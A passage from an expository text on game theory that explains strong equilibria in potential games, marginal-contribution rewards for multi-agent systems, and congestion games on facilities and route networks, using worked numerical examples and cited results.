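It also follows that watching agents learn separately may reveal nothing about whether an outcome withstands group deviations. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, point out that games differing only in non-strategic terms produce identical paths under replicator dynamics, a learning rule that shifts probability towards actions with above-average payoffs. Drivers who learn this way would approach $(a,a)$ along the same path with or without the charge of 3, but $(a,a)$ withstands a joint deviation by the pair only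 with the charge.

### Concavity does not protect against groups

In the previous section, a smooth concave $W$ made every Nash equilibrium strong. With a smooth concave potential, every Nash equilibrium still maximises $P$, but it need not be strong, even if it is unique.

Let two firms choose outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$ between 0 and 6. They have no costs and sell at a price of $12 - q_1 - q_2$, so firm 1 earns

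$$u_1 = q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2),$$

and likewise for firm 2. The game has the potential

$$P = 12(q_1 + q_2) - q_1^2 - q_2^2 - q_1 q_2.$$

This function is strictly concave and has its maximum at $q_1 = q_2 = 4$, the only Nash equilibrium. The price there is 4 and each firm earns 16. If both firms cut output to 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18, while $P$ falls from 48 to 45. Firm 1's non-strategic term is $q_2^2 - 12q_2$, which rises from −32 to −27 when firm 2 cuts back. This gain of 5 exceeds the fall of 3 in $P$, so firm 1 earns 2 more. Because both firms gain from the joint cut, the Nash equilibrium is not a strong equilibrium, and since every strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, the game has none.

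Smaller cuts also raise both profits. If both firms reduce output by $t$, each earns $16 + 4t - 2t^2$, while $P = 48 - 3t^2$. With $t = 0.1$, each firm gains 0.38 and $P$ falls by only 0.03. $P$ is flat in every direction at its maximum, but each firm's profit still rises when the other cuts output, because the price goes up.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint choice at random and privately tells each player its part, and no player can gain by disobeying. Neyman (1997) proved in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games* that when payoffs are bounded, each player chooses from a convex set and the potential is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium randomises only over joint choices that maximise the potential. If the potential is strictly concave and the sets are also compact (as closed intervals are), there is only one correlated equilibrium. A mediator therefore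 cannot get the two firms to produce less than 4 each if they remain free to ignore its advice.

A mediator may do better if players must decide whether to follow its advice before they hear it. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) identifies two-player quadratic games with concave potentials in which this raises payoffs above the Nash level. This commitment does not help in our example, where a direct calculation shows that the firms still average at most 16 each. They need an agreement that binds both firms to reach 18 each.

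### Paying agents for their marginal contribution

Designers of multi-agent systems often start with an objective $W$ and choose each agent's reward to promote it. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, set out two standard options. One is to pay every agent $W$ itself. The other is to pay each agent its marginal contribution,

$$u_i(a) = W(a) - W(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

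where $c_i$ is a fixed baseline action for agent $i$. In many applications the baseline is that the agent is absent. The subtracted amount does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so it is a non-strategic term. Both rewards have $W$ as their potential, and they produce the same Nash equilibria.

Marginal-contribution rewards date back to work at NASA in the 1990s, where David Wolpert and others called them "wonderful life" utilities, after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. According to Piliouras and colleagues, they are now widely used in multi-agent reinforcement learning to assign each agent credit for a joint result.

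The two rewards can differ completely when agents deviate as a group. Suppose two robots can each work at site A or site B. Site A is worth 10 with two robots and 9 with one. Site B has a crate that takes two robots to lift, so it is worth 8 with two robots and 0 with one. $W$ is the total value of both sites, and the baseline treats the robot as absent.

| | **W** | **Shared reward** | **Marginal contribution** |
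|---|---|---|---|
| **Both at A** | 10 | 10 each | 1 each |
| **One at each site** | 9 | 9 each | 9 at A, 0 at B |
| **Both at B** | 8 | 8 each | 8 each |

With either reward, a robot gets 1 more at A than at B whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium has both at A. With the shared reward, this is also a strong equilibrium. With marginal contributions, the robots can move to B together and raise each one's reward from 1 to 8, although $W$ falls from 10 to 8. Each robot's reward is only 1 at A because the other would achieve 9 without it. At B, each gets the full 8 because neither could lift the crate alone. The robots are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and no strong equilibrium exists.

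The effect does not depend on teamwork at B, though teamwork makes it larger. Suppose each of two cameras has a wide setting that covers a common area worth 8 and its own corner worth 1, which the other camera cannot see. On the narrow setting, each camera covers only its own half of the common area, worth 4. $W$ is again 10 with both wide, 9 with one wide and 8 with both narrow. A camera's marginal contribution is the value of what it alone covers, which is 1 when both are wide and 4 when both are narrow. Both cameras therefore get a higher payoff if they switch to narrow together, so that neither covers the other's half.

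In both examples, if a lone agent on the worse option achieves $z$, each agent in the pair receives $8 - z$ when both choose that option and 1 at the optimum. The joint move is therefore profitable whenever $z$ is below 7. More generally, a group gains from lowering $W$ if the value that would remain without each member falls by even more, which agents can bring about by making themselves harder to replace.

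Redundancy can also reduce agents' utilities to zero. *Distributed Planning for Serving Cooperative Tasks with Time Windows* (2021) uses marginal contributions to plan the paths of a robot team, and describes three robots that complete a task any two of them could complete. Each robot's utility is zero because the other two could complete the task without it. If one leaves and the task needs both remaining robots, each of them receives the task's full value, while $W$ is unchanged. The robot that left still receives nothing, so this is a profitable group deviation only under the weak convention, which lets a member move without gaining.

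### The choice of baseline

Brown and colleagues note that the baseline action is arbitrary. This is true for Nash equilibria, but the choice can matter a great deal for groups. If the two robots' baseline is working at B instead of being absent, each robot earns 1 at A and 0 at B whatever the other does, so both working at A becomes a strong equilibrium.

However, using an available action as the baseline does not always solve the problem. In the game from the previous section, $W$ is 10 at $(A,A)$, 6 at $(B,B)$ and 0 otherwise. With $A$ as the baseline, each agent earns $10 - 10 = 0$ at $(A,A)$ and $6 - 0 = 6$ at $(B,B)$. Both outcomes are still Nash equilibria, but the two agents now gain by moving together from $(A,A)$ to $(B,B)$, even though $W$ is lower there, so only $(B,B)$ is strong. With $B$ as the baseline, each agent earns 10 at $(A,A)$ and 0 at $(B,B)$, so only $(A,A)$ is strong.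 A designer who does not know which outcome is optimal therefore cannot tell in advance which baseline keeps the optimum strong.

Subtracting the highest $W$ that the agent could have achieved, given the others' actions, would make every Nash equilibrium strong, as in the adjustment above, including both $(A,A)$ and $(B,B)$. Agents at $(B,B)$ would then have no reason to move to $(A,A)$ together, whereas under the shared reward each would gain 4 by doing so.

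### Why designers use marginal contributions anyway

The main attraction of rewarding agents for their marginal contribution is faster learning. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night was worth most when six agents came. Each agent learned only from the rewards for its own past choices. When a single night counted towards $W$, agents with the shared reward took 1,250 weeks to converge, five times as long as agents rewarded for their marginal contribution. When all nights counted equally, agents with the shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long.

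A shared reward also varies with the choices of the 167 other agents, which makes the effect of an agent's own choice hard to detect. Subtracting the baseline value removes much of this noise, but it also allows a group to gain while $W$ falls.

Wolpert and colleagues call a reward system "factored" if a change by one agent raises that agent's utility exactly when it raises $W$. They say explicitly that the definition does not cover changes by several agents at once. They also consider requiring that any change that benefits all agents must raise $W$, but reject this as a substitute, because splitting each night's value equally among those who attend meets the requirement and still led to poor results in the bar. The three rewards compare as follows:

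| **Reward** | **Does a lone agent's gain always raise W?** | **Does a gain for all agents always raise W?** | **Result in the bar** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | Yes | Yes | Optimal, but slow |
| **Marginal contribution** | Yes | No | Optimal and fast |
| **Equal split** | No | Yes | Poor, and worse over time |

Only the shared reward meets both requirements. The experiment could not show the harm from failing the second, because the agents learned separately and could not agree on a joint move. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, from the same research programme, states that in a factored system one agent's gain can have "arbitrarily adverse effects on other private utilities". The effects can also be favourable, and two agents that can communicate may agree to moves that benefit each other but lower $W$.

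The speed advantage carries over to other problems. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari gave each of 20 agents one item to pack into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents rewarded for their marginal contribution were using 3.3 bins on average, while agents given the shared reward were using 7.8. The paper also shows that any reward equal to $W$ minus a function of the other agents' moves is factored, so designers can choose that function purely to make learning easier. The robot and camera examples are a reason for caution if the agents can coordinate.

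Shared rewards have a further, smaller advantage when communication fails. Brown and colleagues study an agent that can no longer observe another agent whose actions barely affect its payoff. They prove that in some potential games this loss can make every Nash equilibrium arbitrarily bad, however the agent estimates the missing information. Games with a shared reward fare somewhat better, though noisy learning can still lead agents away from good equilibria. The non-strategic term may explain the difference. When an agent's payoff includes this term, another agent's effects on $W$ and on the term can cancel, so the payoff barely changes even though $W$ changes a lot. This can't happen when the payoff is $W$ alone.

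A compromise is to reward each agent with a weighted average of $W$ and the agent's marginal contribution, with weights $m$ and $1 - m$. $W$ is still the potential, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. Each robot then receives $1 + 9m$ at A and 8 at B, so the optimum withstands a joint deviation by the pair when $m$ is at least 7/9. For the cameras, the threshold is 3/5. Both thresholds are high enough to bring back much of the noise that marginal contributions remove.

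## Crowding games in which every equilibrium withstands groups

In a potential game, the members of a group can all gain while the potential falls, because they change one another's non-strategic terms. Van Megen and colleagues describe a class of games in which this never happens. They illustrate it with identical bees that each choose one flower to visit. The more bees visit a flower, the less nectar each one gets. A similar problem arises when unemployed workers choose a country to move to, because each arrival makes jobs there harder to find.

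The games in this class meet five conditions:

- All players choose from the same finite list of facilities.
- Each player chooses exactly one facility.
- A player's payoff depends only on its facility and the number of players there, not on who they are or what players elsewhere do.
- An extra user never raises a facility's payoff.
- All users of a facility receive the same payoff.

One list of numbers per facility therefore describes the whole game. The list for facility $f$ is $w_f(1) \ge w_f(2) \ge \dots \ge w_f(n)$, where $w_f(k)$ is what each user receives when the facility has $k$ users. The theorem is that the Nash equilibria, the strong equilibria and the potential maximisers of such a game are the same joint choices. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) returns to this class of games with an emphasis on computing the maximisers.

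*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) describes an experiment in which a biologist fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish divided themselves in proportion to the food supply, so no fish could eat more by switching ends. For example, if one end supplies 12 units and the other 6, four fish go to the first end and two to the second, and each gets 3 units. If the fish at each end share the food equally, the theorem also implies that no group of fish could all eat more by rearranging themselves.

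The class is small compared with the class of all potential games. With two players and ten facilities, 20 numbers specify a game in the class, while the potential games of that size form a 119-dimensional space.

### The potential as a sum of payoffs

Let $n_f(a)$ be the number of players who choose facility $f$ in the joint choice $a$. Rosenthal's potential is

$$P(a) = \sum_f \sum_{k=1}^{n_f(a)} w_f(k).$$

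The potential function adds up each facility's listed payoffs, from the payoff for one user to the payoff for its current number of users. If a player moves from $g$ to $f$, the sum loses the last payoff counted for $g$, which is the player's old payoff, and gains the next payoff on the list for $f$, which is the player's new payoff. The sum therefore changes by exactly as much as the player's payoff, whether or not crowding lowers payoffs.

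When the lists never rise, maximising $P$ is easy. With $n$ players, one picks the $n$ largest entries, reading each list from the left. Van Megen and colleagues give an example with four players and three facilities:

| | **1 user** | **2 users** | **3 users** | **4 users** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **g** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **h** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four largest entries are 5, 4, 3 and either of the 2s, so the maximum of $P$ is 14. Taking the 2 from $f$ puts three players on $f$ and one on $g$, while taking it from $g$ puts two on each. Since it doesn't matter which players go where, 10 of the 81 joint choices maximise $P$. These are also the game's Nash equilibria and strong equilibria.

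None of these equilibria gives the highest total payoff. The total is 11 with three players on $f$ and 10 with two on each, but it would be 12 with two players on $f$, one on $g$ and one on $h$. That arrangement is not an equilibrium, because the player on $h$ would receive 1 and could get 2 by moving to $f$.

Sbabou and colleagues show that the Nash equilibria of these games correspond exactly to the ways of picking the $n$ best entries. If no two entries tie, all equilibria have the same number of users at each facility and differ only in who goes where. Because picking the best entries requires only a ranking, squaring all the numbers in the table would change the potential but leave the same ten strong equilibria.

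The formula implies that removing a player from a joint choice lowers $P$ by exactly that player's payoff, so each player receives its marginal contribution to $P$, with absence as the baseline. The two robots in the previous section played a game of this type, with the list (9, 1) for site A and (0, 8) for site B. Their game fails only the crowding condition, because a second robot at B raises the payoff there from 0 to 8.

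Designers can therefore use marginal-contribution rewards in some settings without risking group deviations from equilibrium. Suppose identical agents each choose one site, $W$ is the sum of the sites' values, and each extra agent at a site adds no more value than the one before. Then $P = W$ and the theorem applies, so every Nash equilibrium is optimal and strong. If a lone robot could achieve 5 of the 8 units at B, B's list would be (5, 3). The robots would split up for a total of 14, and the one earning 9 at A would have no reason to join any deviation.

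### Why no group can gain

Suppose that $a$ is a Nash equilibrium and that a group moves, taking the players to $b$, with every member gaining. Suppose also that some facility $f$ has more users in $b$ than in $a$. Then at least one member of the group moved to $f$ from another facility $g$. Had that member moved alone, $f$ would have been no more crowded than it is in $b$, so

$$w_f(n_f(a)+1) \ge w_f(n_f(b)) > w_g(n_g(a)).$$

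The member could therefore have gained by moving alone, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium. So no facility has more users in $b$ than in $a$, and since the number of players is fixed, none has fewer either.

The group's members have thus only exchanged places, and each facility gives the same payoff as before. The member who had the highest payoff before the move can only have moved to a facility that another member left, where the payoff was no higher. That member therefore cannot gain, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group does.

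It remains to show that every Nash equilibrium maximises $P$. Let $a$ and $b$ be Nash equilibria, and suppose $f$ has more users in $b$ while $g$ has more in $a$. Then

$$w_f(n_f(b)) \ge w_g(n_g(b)+1) \ge w_g(n_g(a)) \ge w_f(n_f(a)+1) \ge w_f(n_f(b)).$$

Two of these inequalities hold because nobody gains by moving alone from $f$ to $g$ at $b$, or from $g$ to $f$ at $a$. The other two hold because payoffs never rise with crowding. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Every entry that counts towards the potential at only one of the two equilibria therefore has the same value, like the two 2s in the example. Each potential is a sum of $n$ entries, so the two potentials are equal. Since at least one Nash equilibrium maximises $P$, all of them do.

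### When extra users help

The proof requires that a player who moves to $f$ alone does at least as well there as it would if it moved with the rest of its group. This fails in the three-player game from the first section, where each user of $f$ receives 4, 0 or 5 when $f$ has one, two or three users. When one player is on $f$ and two are on $g$, a player who joins $f$ alone gets 0, but if both join, each gets 5.

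If extra users never lower the payoff at any facility, a strong equilibrium again always exists. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games*, construct one for games in which each player chooses one facility, even if some facilities are open only to some players. They calculate the payoff at each facility if everyone who can use it did so, and assign all those players to the facility with the highest payoff. They then repeat this with the remaining players. The players placed first already have the highest payoff in the game, so they will not join any deviation. If they stay, the players placed next have the highest payoff still available, and so on.

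But other Nash equilibria may not be strong. In Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's example, two players share the cost of whichever facility they use, and the facilities cost 2 and 1. If both use the expensive one, each pays 1. A player who switches to the other facility alone would still pay 1, but if both switch, each pays 0.5.

Maximising the potential can also select a Nash equilibrium that is not strong. Suppose two players choose between $f$, which gives 0 to a lone user and 5 each to two users, and $g$, which gives 4 to a lone user and 4.5 each to two. $P$ reaches its maximum of 8.5 when both choose $g$, which is a Nash equilibrium. But if both move to $f$, they get 5 each. Both choosing $f$ is the only strong equilibrium, although $P$ is only 5 there.

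### When players have different lists of facilities

Every Nash equilibrium is still strong when some facilities are open only to some players. The same argument applies, because a player who gains by moving to $f$ with a group must be allowed to use $f$ and so could have moved there alone.

But the equilibria can now have different potentials. In an example from van Megen and colleagues, three players can use $f$ or $h$ and two can use $g$ or $h$. The payoffs are:

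| | **1 user** | **2 users** | **3 users** | **4 or 5 users** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **g** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **h** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At one equilibrium, three players use $f$, one uses $g$ and one uses $h$, so the potential is $4 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 12$. At another, two use $f$, two use $g$ and one player who could use $f$ uses $h$, so the potential is $4 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 13$. The proof that all equilibria have equal potential compares what a user of $f$ earns with what it could earn at $g$. Here a player earning 1 at $f$ would earn 2 at $g$, but $g$ is not on its list.

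The players could get from the worse equilibrium to the better one in two steps. The player on $h$ moves to $g$, where it still gets 2, and a player on $f$ then takes the free place on $h$ and goes from 1 to 2. This is not a profitable group deviation, because the player who moves to $g$ gains nothing. It does count under the weak convention, which allows some members to break even.

### When players value facilities differently

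People may differ in how much they like a place and how much they mind a crowd, so the condition that all users of a facility receive the same payoff is implausible for them. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (1997), in *Equilibria in a model with partial rivalry*, drop this condition and keep the others, including the condition that extra users never help, which they call "partial rivalry". They prove that a strong equilibrium always exists, although the game may have no potential and some Nash equilibria may not be strong.

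One of Milchtaich's examples from 1996 shows both problems. With numbers that fit his conditions, two players choose among three rooms, and each has a favourite room that is worthless to it if shared:

| | **Room 1** | **Room 2** | **Room 3** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3 alone, 0 shared | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 2** | 2 | 3 alone, 0 shared | 1 |

In $(1,2)$, player 1 is in room 1 and player 2 is in room 2. Both $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ are Nash equilibria, but each player gets 3 at $(1,2)$ and only 2 at $(2,1)$. At $(2,1)$, neither player wants to enter its favourite room while the other is there, but both gain if they swap. The argument about the member with the highest payoff fails because the same place is now worth 2 to one player and 3 to the other.

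Profitable solo moves can also form a cycle. Suppose both players start in room 2. Player 2 leaves for room 3, player 1 moves to room 1, and player 2 follows it there. Player 1 then leaves for room 3, player 2 goes back to room 2, and player 1 joins it, so both are back in room 2. The mover gains 1 at every step, so no function of the joint choice can rise with every profitable solo move, which rules out even an ordinal potential.

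A strong equilibrium nevertheless exists, as Hoefer and Skopalik show in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria*. The step showing that no facility gains users still holds, because it compares only one player's own payoffs. Any profitable group deviation from a Nash equilibrium is therefore an exchange of places, which benefits the group's members and leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged. The exchange leads to another Nash equilibrium because it makes no solo move more attractive. Each exchange also raises the sum of payoffs, so the exchanges must eventually stop at a strong equilibrium, with the same number of users at each facility as at the start.

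*Crowding Games are Sequentially Solvable* (Milchtaich, 1998) shows that a Nash equilibrium is strong if no other equilibrium is better for some players and worse for none. If no player is indifferent between two facilities, whatever the number of users at each, these are the only strong equilibria.

Konishi and colleagues prove that Nash and strong equilibria coincide when there is a continuum of players, each too small to affect crowding. This holds even if players value facilities differently. A player who would like another's place can move to that facility without swapping, because one more user makes no difference there. *A Hydraulic Approach to Equilibria of Resource Selection Games* (2014) finds the same result when players share the same cost functions, and shows that each facility's cost is then the same at every equilibrium.

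A similar argument works for a finite number of players. Suppose one extra user never lowers anyone's payoff at a facility by more than $d$. A player who would gain more than $d$ by taking someone's place would also gain by joining that facility while the other person stayed, which a Nash equilibrium rules out. Profitable group deviations are always exchanges of places, so no member can gain more than $d$ from one. In the game with three rooms, $d$ is 3, so the bound is of little use, but on a road with thousands of drivers $d$ may be negligible.

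The condition that players care only about how many others are at their facility, not who they are, matters more. Konishi and colleagues report that without it even a Nash equilibrium may not exist. For example, three players choose between two rooms, where player 1 wants to avoid player 2, player 2 wants to avoid player 3, and player 3 wants to avoid player 1. At a Nash equilibrium all three would have to be in different rooms, but there are only two. Similarly, Milchtaich (1996) reports that if some animals take a larger share of the food than others and there are more than two feeding places, there may be no Nash equilibrium. When likes and dislikes are mutual and add up over pairs, the game has a potential again. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (2026), in *Coalitional Stability in a Class of Social Interactions Games*, examine which group deviations this potential can rule out.

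### Ties and coin tosses

The earlier example of three jobs on two identical machines shows that the theorem does not extend to the weak convention, even under all five conditions. It can also fail there when the facilities differ. In an example from van Megen and colleagues, three players choose between $f$, which pays each user 4, 2 or 0 when it has one, two or three users, and $g$, which pays 3, 2 or 1. When two players use $f$ and one uses $g$, one of the pair on $f$ can move to $g$ and still get 2, while its partner's payoff rises from 2 to 4. When one player uses $f$ and two use $g$, one of the pair on $g$ can move to $f$ and still get 2, while its partner's payoff rises from 2 to 3. These are the only two kinds of equilibrium, so the game has no strictly strong equilibrium.

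If no entry in one facility's list equals an entry in another's, every Nash equilibrium is strictly strong. Under the weak convention, a group can send an extra user to a facility only if that user breaks even, which requires a tie between two entries in different lists. Without such ties, the group's members can only exchange places, so any gain for one member is a loss for another.

Ties are unavoidable when the facilities are identical. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, study this case, with costs that rise with use and players who may have different lists of facilities. They prove that, for any partition of the players fixed in advance, some outcome withstands weakly improving deviations by single players, by each group in the partition, and by all players together. Two players from different groups might still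 have a joint deviation that helps one and leaves the other no worse off.

Groups that can toss a coin together are a more serious problem. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz point out that when crowding hurts, even a game with two players and two actions may have no equilibrium that withstands jointly randomised deviations. Suppose $f$ gives 6 to a lone user and 2 to each of two users, while $g$ gives 1 and 0 respectively. Both players choose $f$ and get 2 each, which is a strong equilibrium by the theorem. But if they toss a coin to decide who goes to $g$, each expects $(6 + 1)/2 = 3.5$. Agents that meet repeatedly could get the same average by taking turns. By contrast, when extra users never lower payoffs and each player chooses one facility, every strong equilibrium also withstands randomised deviations.

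### When players use several facilities at once

The two cameras from the previous section show why each player must choose only one facility. We can treat each half of the common area as a facility worth 4 to a camera that uses it alone and 0 to each camera if both use it, and each corner as a facility worth 1. A second user never raises a payoff, but a camera on the wide setting uses both halves and its own corner, while one on the narrow setting uses only its own half. As before, both cameras gain by switching from wide to narrow together.

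The proof fails because each camera can leave one facility without joining another. When both narrow, the number of users falls from two to one in each half of the common area and from one to zero in each corner. If each player uses exactly one facility, the number of users can fall at one facility only if it rises at another, and any player who gains by moving to a facility where the number rose would also have gained by moving there alone. Drivers whose routes consist of several roads can also reduce crowding on some roads without adding to it elsewhere, so whether a group of drivers can gain depends on the shape of the network.

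## Route networks in which every equilibrium withstands groups

In a network congestion game, each player travels from an origin to a destination along one-way roads. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads, and each road's cost depends only on how many players use it. These games also have Rosenthal's potential. If every route is a single road and costs rise with use, every Nash equilibrium is strong by the theorem on single facilities. On longer routes, players may be able to reduce each other's costs by avoiding crowded roads at different points, depending on the shape of the network.

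Costs that "rise" with use may also stay the same when a user joins, and so may costs that "fall".

### Two beaches and two days

Milchtaich (2006), in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, describes weekend visitors to a seaside town with two beaches. The North Beach is closer, but it fills up faster. Milchtaich's version has a very large number of visitors, but two are enough to show the problem. With the same cost functions, each visitor's cost per day is:

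| | **One visitor** | **Two visitors** |
|---|---|---|
| **North Beach** | 1 | 2 |
| **South Beach** | 2.5 | 3 |

The weekend can be drawn as a small network. Two parallel roads, one for each beach, run from the start to a midpoint and represent Saturday's choice. Two more run from the midpoint to the end and represent Sunday's.

On each day, the North Beach has a lower cost whatever the other visitor does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both visitors go north on both days, at a total cost of 4 each. But if one goes south on Saturday and the other goes south on Sunday, each has a total cost of only $1 + 2.5 = 3.5$, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

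No such deal is possible on a single day, because the visitor who goes south loses 0.5 while the other gains 1. Over two days, they can take turns going south, and both end up 0.5 better off. This raises Rosenthal's potential, which adds up costs here, from 6 to 7.

A rule against going north on both days would solve the problem, because taking turns would then be a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is also strong. The two visitors' costs add up to at least 3.5 on any day, and so to at least 7 over the weekend, which means no plan can bring both visitors below 3.5. In the version with many visitors, Milchtaich shows that a charge for going north twice could make everyone better off in this way, but entry fees for the individual beaches could not.

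### Series-parallel and extension-parallel networks

We can build many networks from single roads using two operations. A parallel join gives two networks the same start and the same end. A series join makes the end of one network the start of the other.

A network is series-parallel if these two operations are enough to build it. A series-parallel network is extension-parallel if at least one side of every series join is a single road. For example, suppose drivers can get from home to work by a motorway, or by a bridge followed by either of two streets. This network is extension-parallel because its only series join connects a single road, the bridge, to the pair of streets. The beach network is series-parallel but not extension-parallel, because it joins two pairs of roads in series.

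Some networks are not even series-parallel. The best-known example, the Wheatstone network, has two towns, A and B, between home and work. The roads from home to A and from B to work are fast, and the roads from home to B and from A to work are slow. A fast link road runs from A to B. With Milchtaich's travel times for two drivers, a fast road takes 4 minutes if one driver uses it and 7 if both do, and a slow road takes 16 minutes for one and 17 for both. The route along all three fast roads is the quickest for each driver whatever the other does, so both take it and need 21 minutes. If they drove through different towns and avoided the link, each would need 20. This is Braess's paradox, in which closing a road makes everyone's journey quicker.

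### Rising costs

Holzman and Monderer prove that if costs rise with use, every Nash equilibrium on an extension-parallel network is strong, wherever the players start and finish. Holzman and Law-yone (2003), in *Network structure and strong equilibrium in route selection games*, prove that on any other network, rising costs can be chosen so that the game has no strong equilibrium, even if all players share an origin and a destination.

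The negative result shows only that bad costs exist. If the South Beach cost 10 instead of 2.5 or 3, going south would never be worthwhile, and both visitors going north twice would be a strong equilibrium.

The theory began with Holzman and Law-Yone (1997), in *Strong equilibrium in congestion games*, which covers players who choose sets of facilities of any kind, not just roads. Its central idea is the "bad configuration", which consists of two facilities $x$ and $y$ and three options:

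- an option that uses both $x$ and $y$;
- an option that uses $x$ but not $y$;
- an option that uses $y$ but not $x$.

In the seaside example, $x$ and $y$ are the North Beach on Saturday and the North Beach on Sunday. In the Wheatstone network, they are the fast road out of home and the fast road into work. In the example of the two cameras from earlier sections, they are the two halves of the common area.

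Holzman and Law-Yone proved that a set of options has no bad configuration exactly when it fits on a tree where each facility appears at most once and each option is a path starting at the root. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Greediness and Equilibrium in Congestion Games*, give an example with the six options ABG, AH, CI, CFJ, DEK and DEL. The root branches to A, C and D, and A branches to H and to B, which leads to G. The order on the tree can differ from the order of travel. If two streets merge into a bridge, the bridge comes first on the tree because both routes use it.

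Checking for bad configurations is easy when there are not too many options, because it only requires going through every pair of facilities and every triple of options. But a large road network may have an enormous number of routes.

### Why the tree rules out group deviations

The proof is short if all players have the same origin and destination. Each route is then a path from the root of the tree to a leaf. Suppose a group leaves a Nash equilibrium and every member gains. Take any member $i$ and follow its old route down the tree, stopping just before the first road that loses users.

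The number of users at that point has not fallen, so another branch from it must have gained users. Following roads that gained users leads down to a leaf, and some member $j$ must have switched to the route that ends there. If no road on $i$'s old route loses users, some member $j$ uses that route after the move.

Now suppose $i$ alone had switched to $j$'s new route. On the roads that this route shares with $i$'s old route, the number of users would have stayed the same, and the group's move did not reduce it. On the other roads, $i$ would have added one user, and the group's move added at least one. So $i$ would have paid no more than $j$ pays after the group's move. Since nobody can gain alone at a Nash equilibrium,

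$$\text{old cost of } i \le \text{new cost of } j < \text{old cost of } j.$$

Each member would therefore need a fellow member whose old cost was higher than its own. The member with the highest old cost cannot have one, so no such group exists. This argument fails in the seaside example because no route there consists only of roads that gain users. Each visitor's new plan combines a beach that gained a user with one that lost a user, and a visitor who switched alone would find the second beach more crowded than after the joint move.

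The proof is harder when players have different origins and destinations, because bad configurations can appear even on extension-parallel networks. Suppose a bridge leads to a junction where two streets begin. If one player only crosses the bridge, another travels only from the junction onwards and a third makes the whole journey, their routes contain a bad configuration. This configuration is harmless because no player can choose among all three routes. Holzman and Monderer handle such cases by extending every route to the full length of the network, then tracing a cycle of group members who take one another's places.

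Their theorem does not cover rules that bar particular players from particular roads. Suppose two drivers choose between bridges A and B. Each bridge is free if one driver uses it and costs each driver 10 if both do. Behind each bridge, one street is free and the other costs 1. Driver 1 may use only the paid street behind A and the free street behind B, while driver 2 may use only the free street behind A and the paid street behind B. If driver 1 takes A and driver 2 takes B, each pays 1, and neither wants to join the other for 10. But if they swap bridges, both travel for free. The network is extension-parallel and costs rise with use, yet this Nash equilibrium is not strong. Like the favourite rooms in the previous section, the bans make the same bridge worth more to one driver than to the other.

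### Simple choices and large crowds

On a tree, players can reach a strong equilibrium without much foresight. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky study identical players who arrive one at a time, choose the best option given the earlier choices and never switch. They assume that an extra user always makes a facility strictly worse and that no option contains another. If the options fit on a tree, the outcomes of this process are exactly the Nash equilibria, and therefore the strong equilibria. Otherwise, the outcomes and the Nash equilibria can differ.

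In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose two of three facilities. A player who uses a facility alone receives 10 from A, 8 from B or 8 from C. If both use the same facility, each receives 1 from A, 7 from B or 6 from C. If the first player picks A and C, the second picks B and C. The first player then receives 16, but would have received 17 with A and B.

Milchtaich studies networks of two-way roads with so many travellers that no single one noticeably affects congestion. In this setting, the condition is that every route includes a road that no other route uses. If extra traffic always raises costs, every Nash equilibrium on such a network withstands groups even under the weak convention, and even if travellers value the roads differently. With finitely many travellers, such differences can make the result fail on any network with at least two routes.

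Every network that fails Milchtaich's condition contains the Wheatstone network, the beach network, or the beach network with an extra road between the two pairs. When roads are one-way, an equilibrium may fail to withstand groups even if every route has a road that no other route uses. In the one-way Wheatstone network, each of the three routes has such a road, but both drivers can still gain if they both avoid the link.

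### Falling costs

If users split the cost of building or maintaining a road, each pays less as more of them use it. As with single facilities, a Nash equilibrium then need not be strong. Holzman and Monderer give an example with two drivers, where road $a$ costs 2 for a lone user and nothing for two, and road $b$ costs 2 for a lone user and 1 each for two:

| | **Second driver: a** | **Second driver: b** |
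|---|---|---|
| **First driver: a** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **First driver: b** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ are Nash equilibria, but only $(a,a)$ is strong. The two drivers have the same cost in every cell, so this is a common-interest game. At $(b,b)$, as with the two agents on the worse channel, neither driver can lower the cost by switching alone, but they can lower it by switching together.

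If all players have the same origin and destination, a strong equilibrium exists on every network. Everyone takes the route that is cheapest per person when all players use it. No player could pay less under any joint choice, because a road never becomes cheaper per person when fewer people use it.

Players with different origins or destinations cannot share everything, so the shape of the network matters again. Holzman and Monderer define a multiextension-parallel network as a series-parallel network in which every series join involves at least one bundle of parallel roads, which may be a single road. The beach network qualifies because it joins two such bundles. These are the networks that guarantee a strong equilibrium:

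| **Players' locations** | **Rising costs** | **Falling costs** |
|---|---|---|
| **Same origin and destination** | Extension-parallel | All networks |
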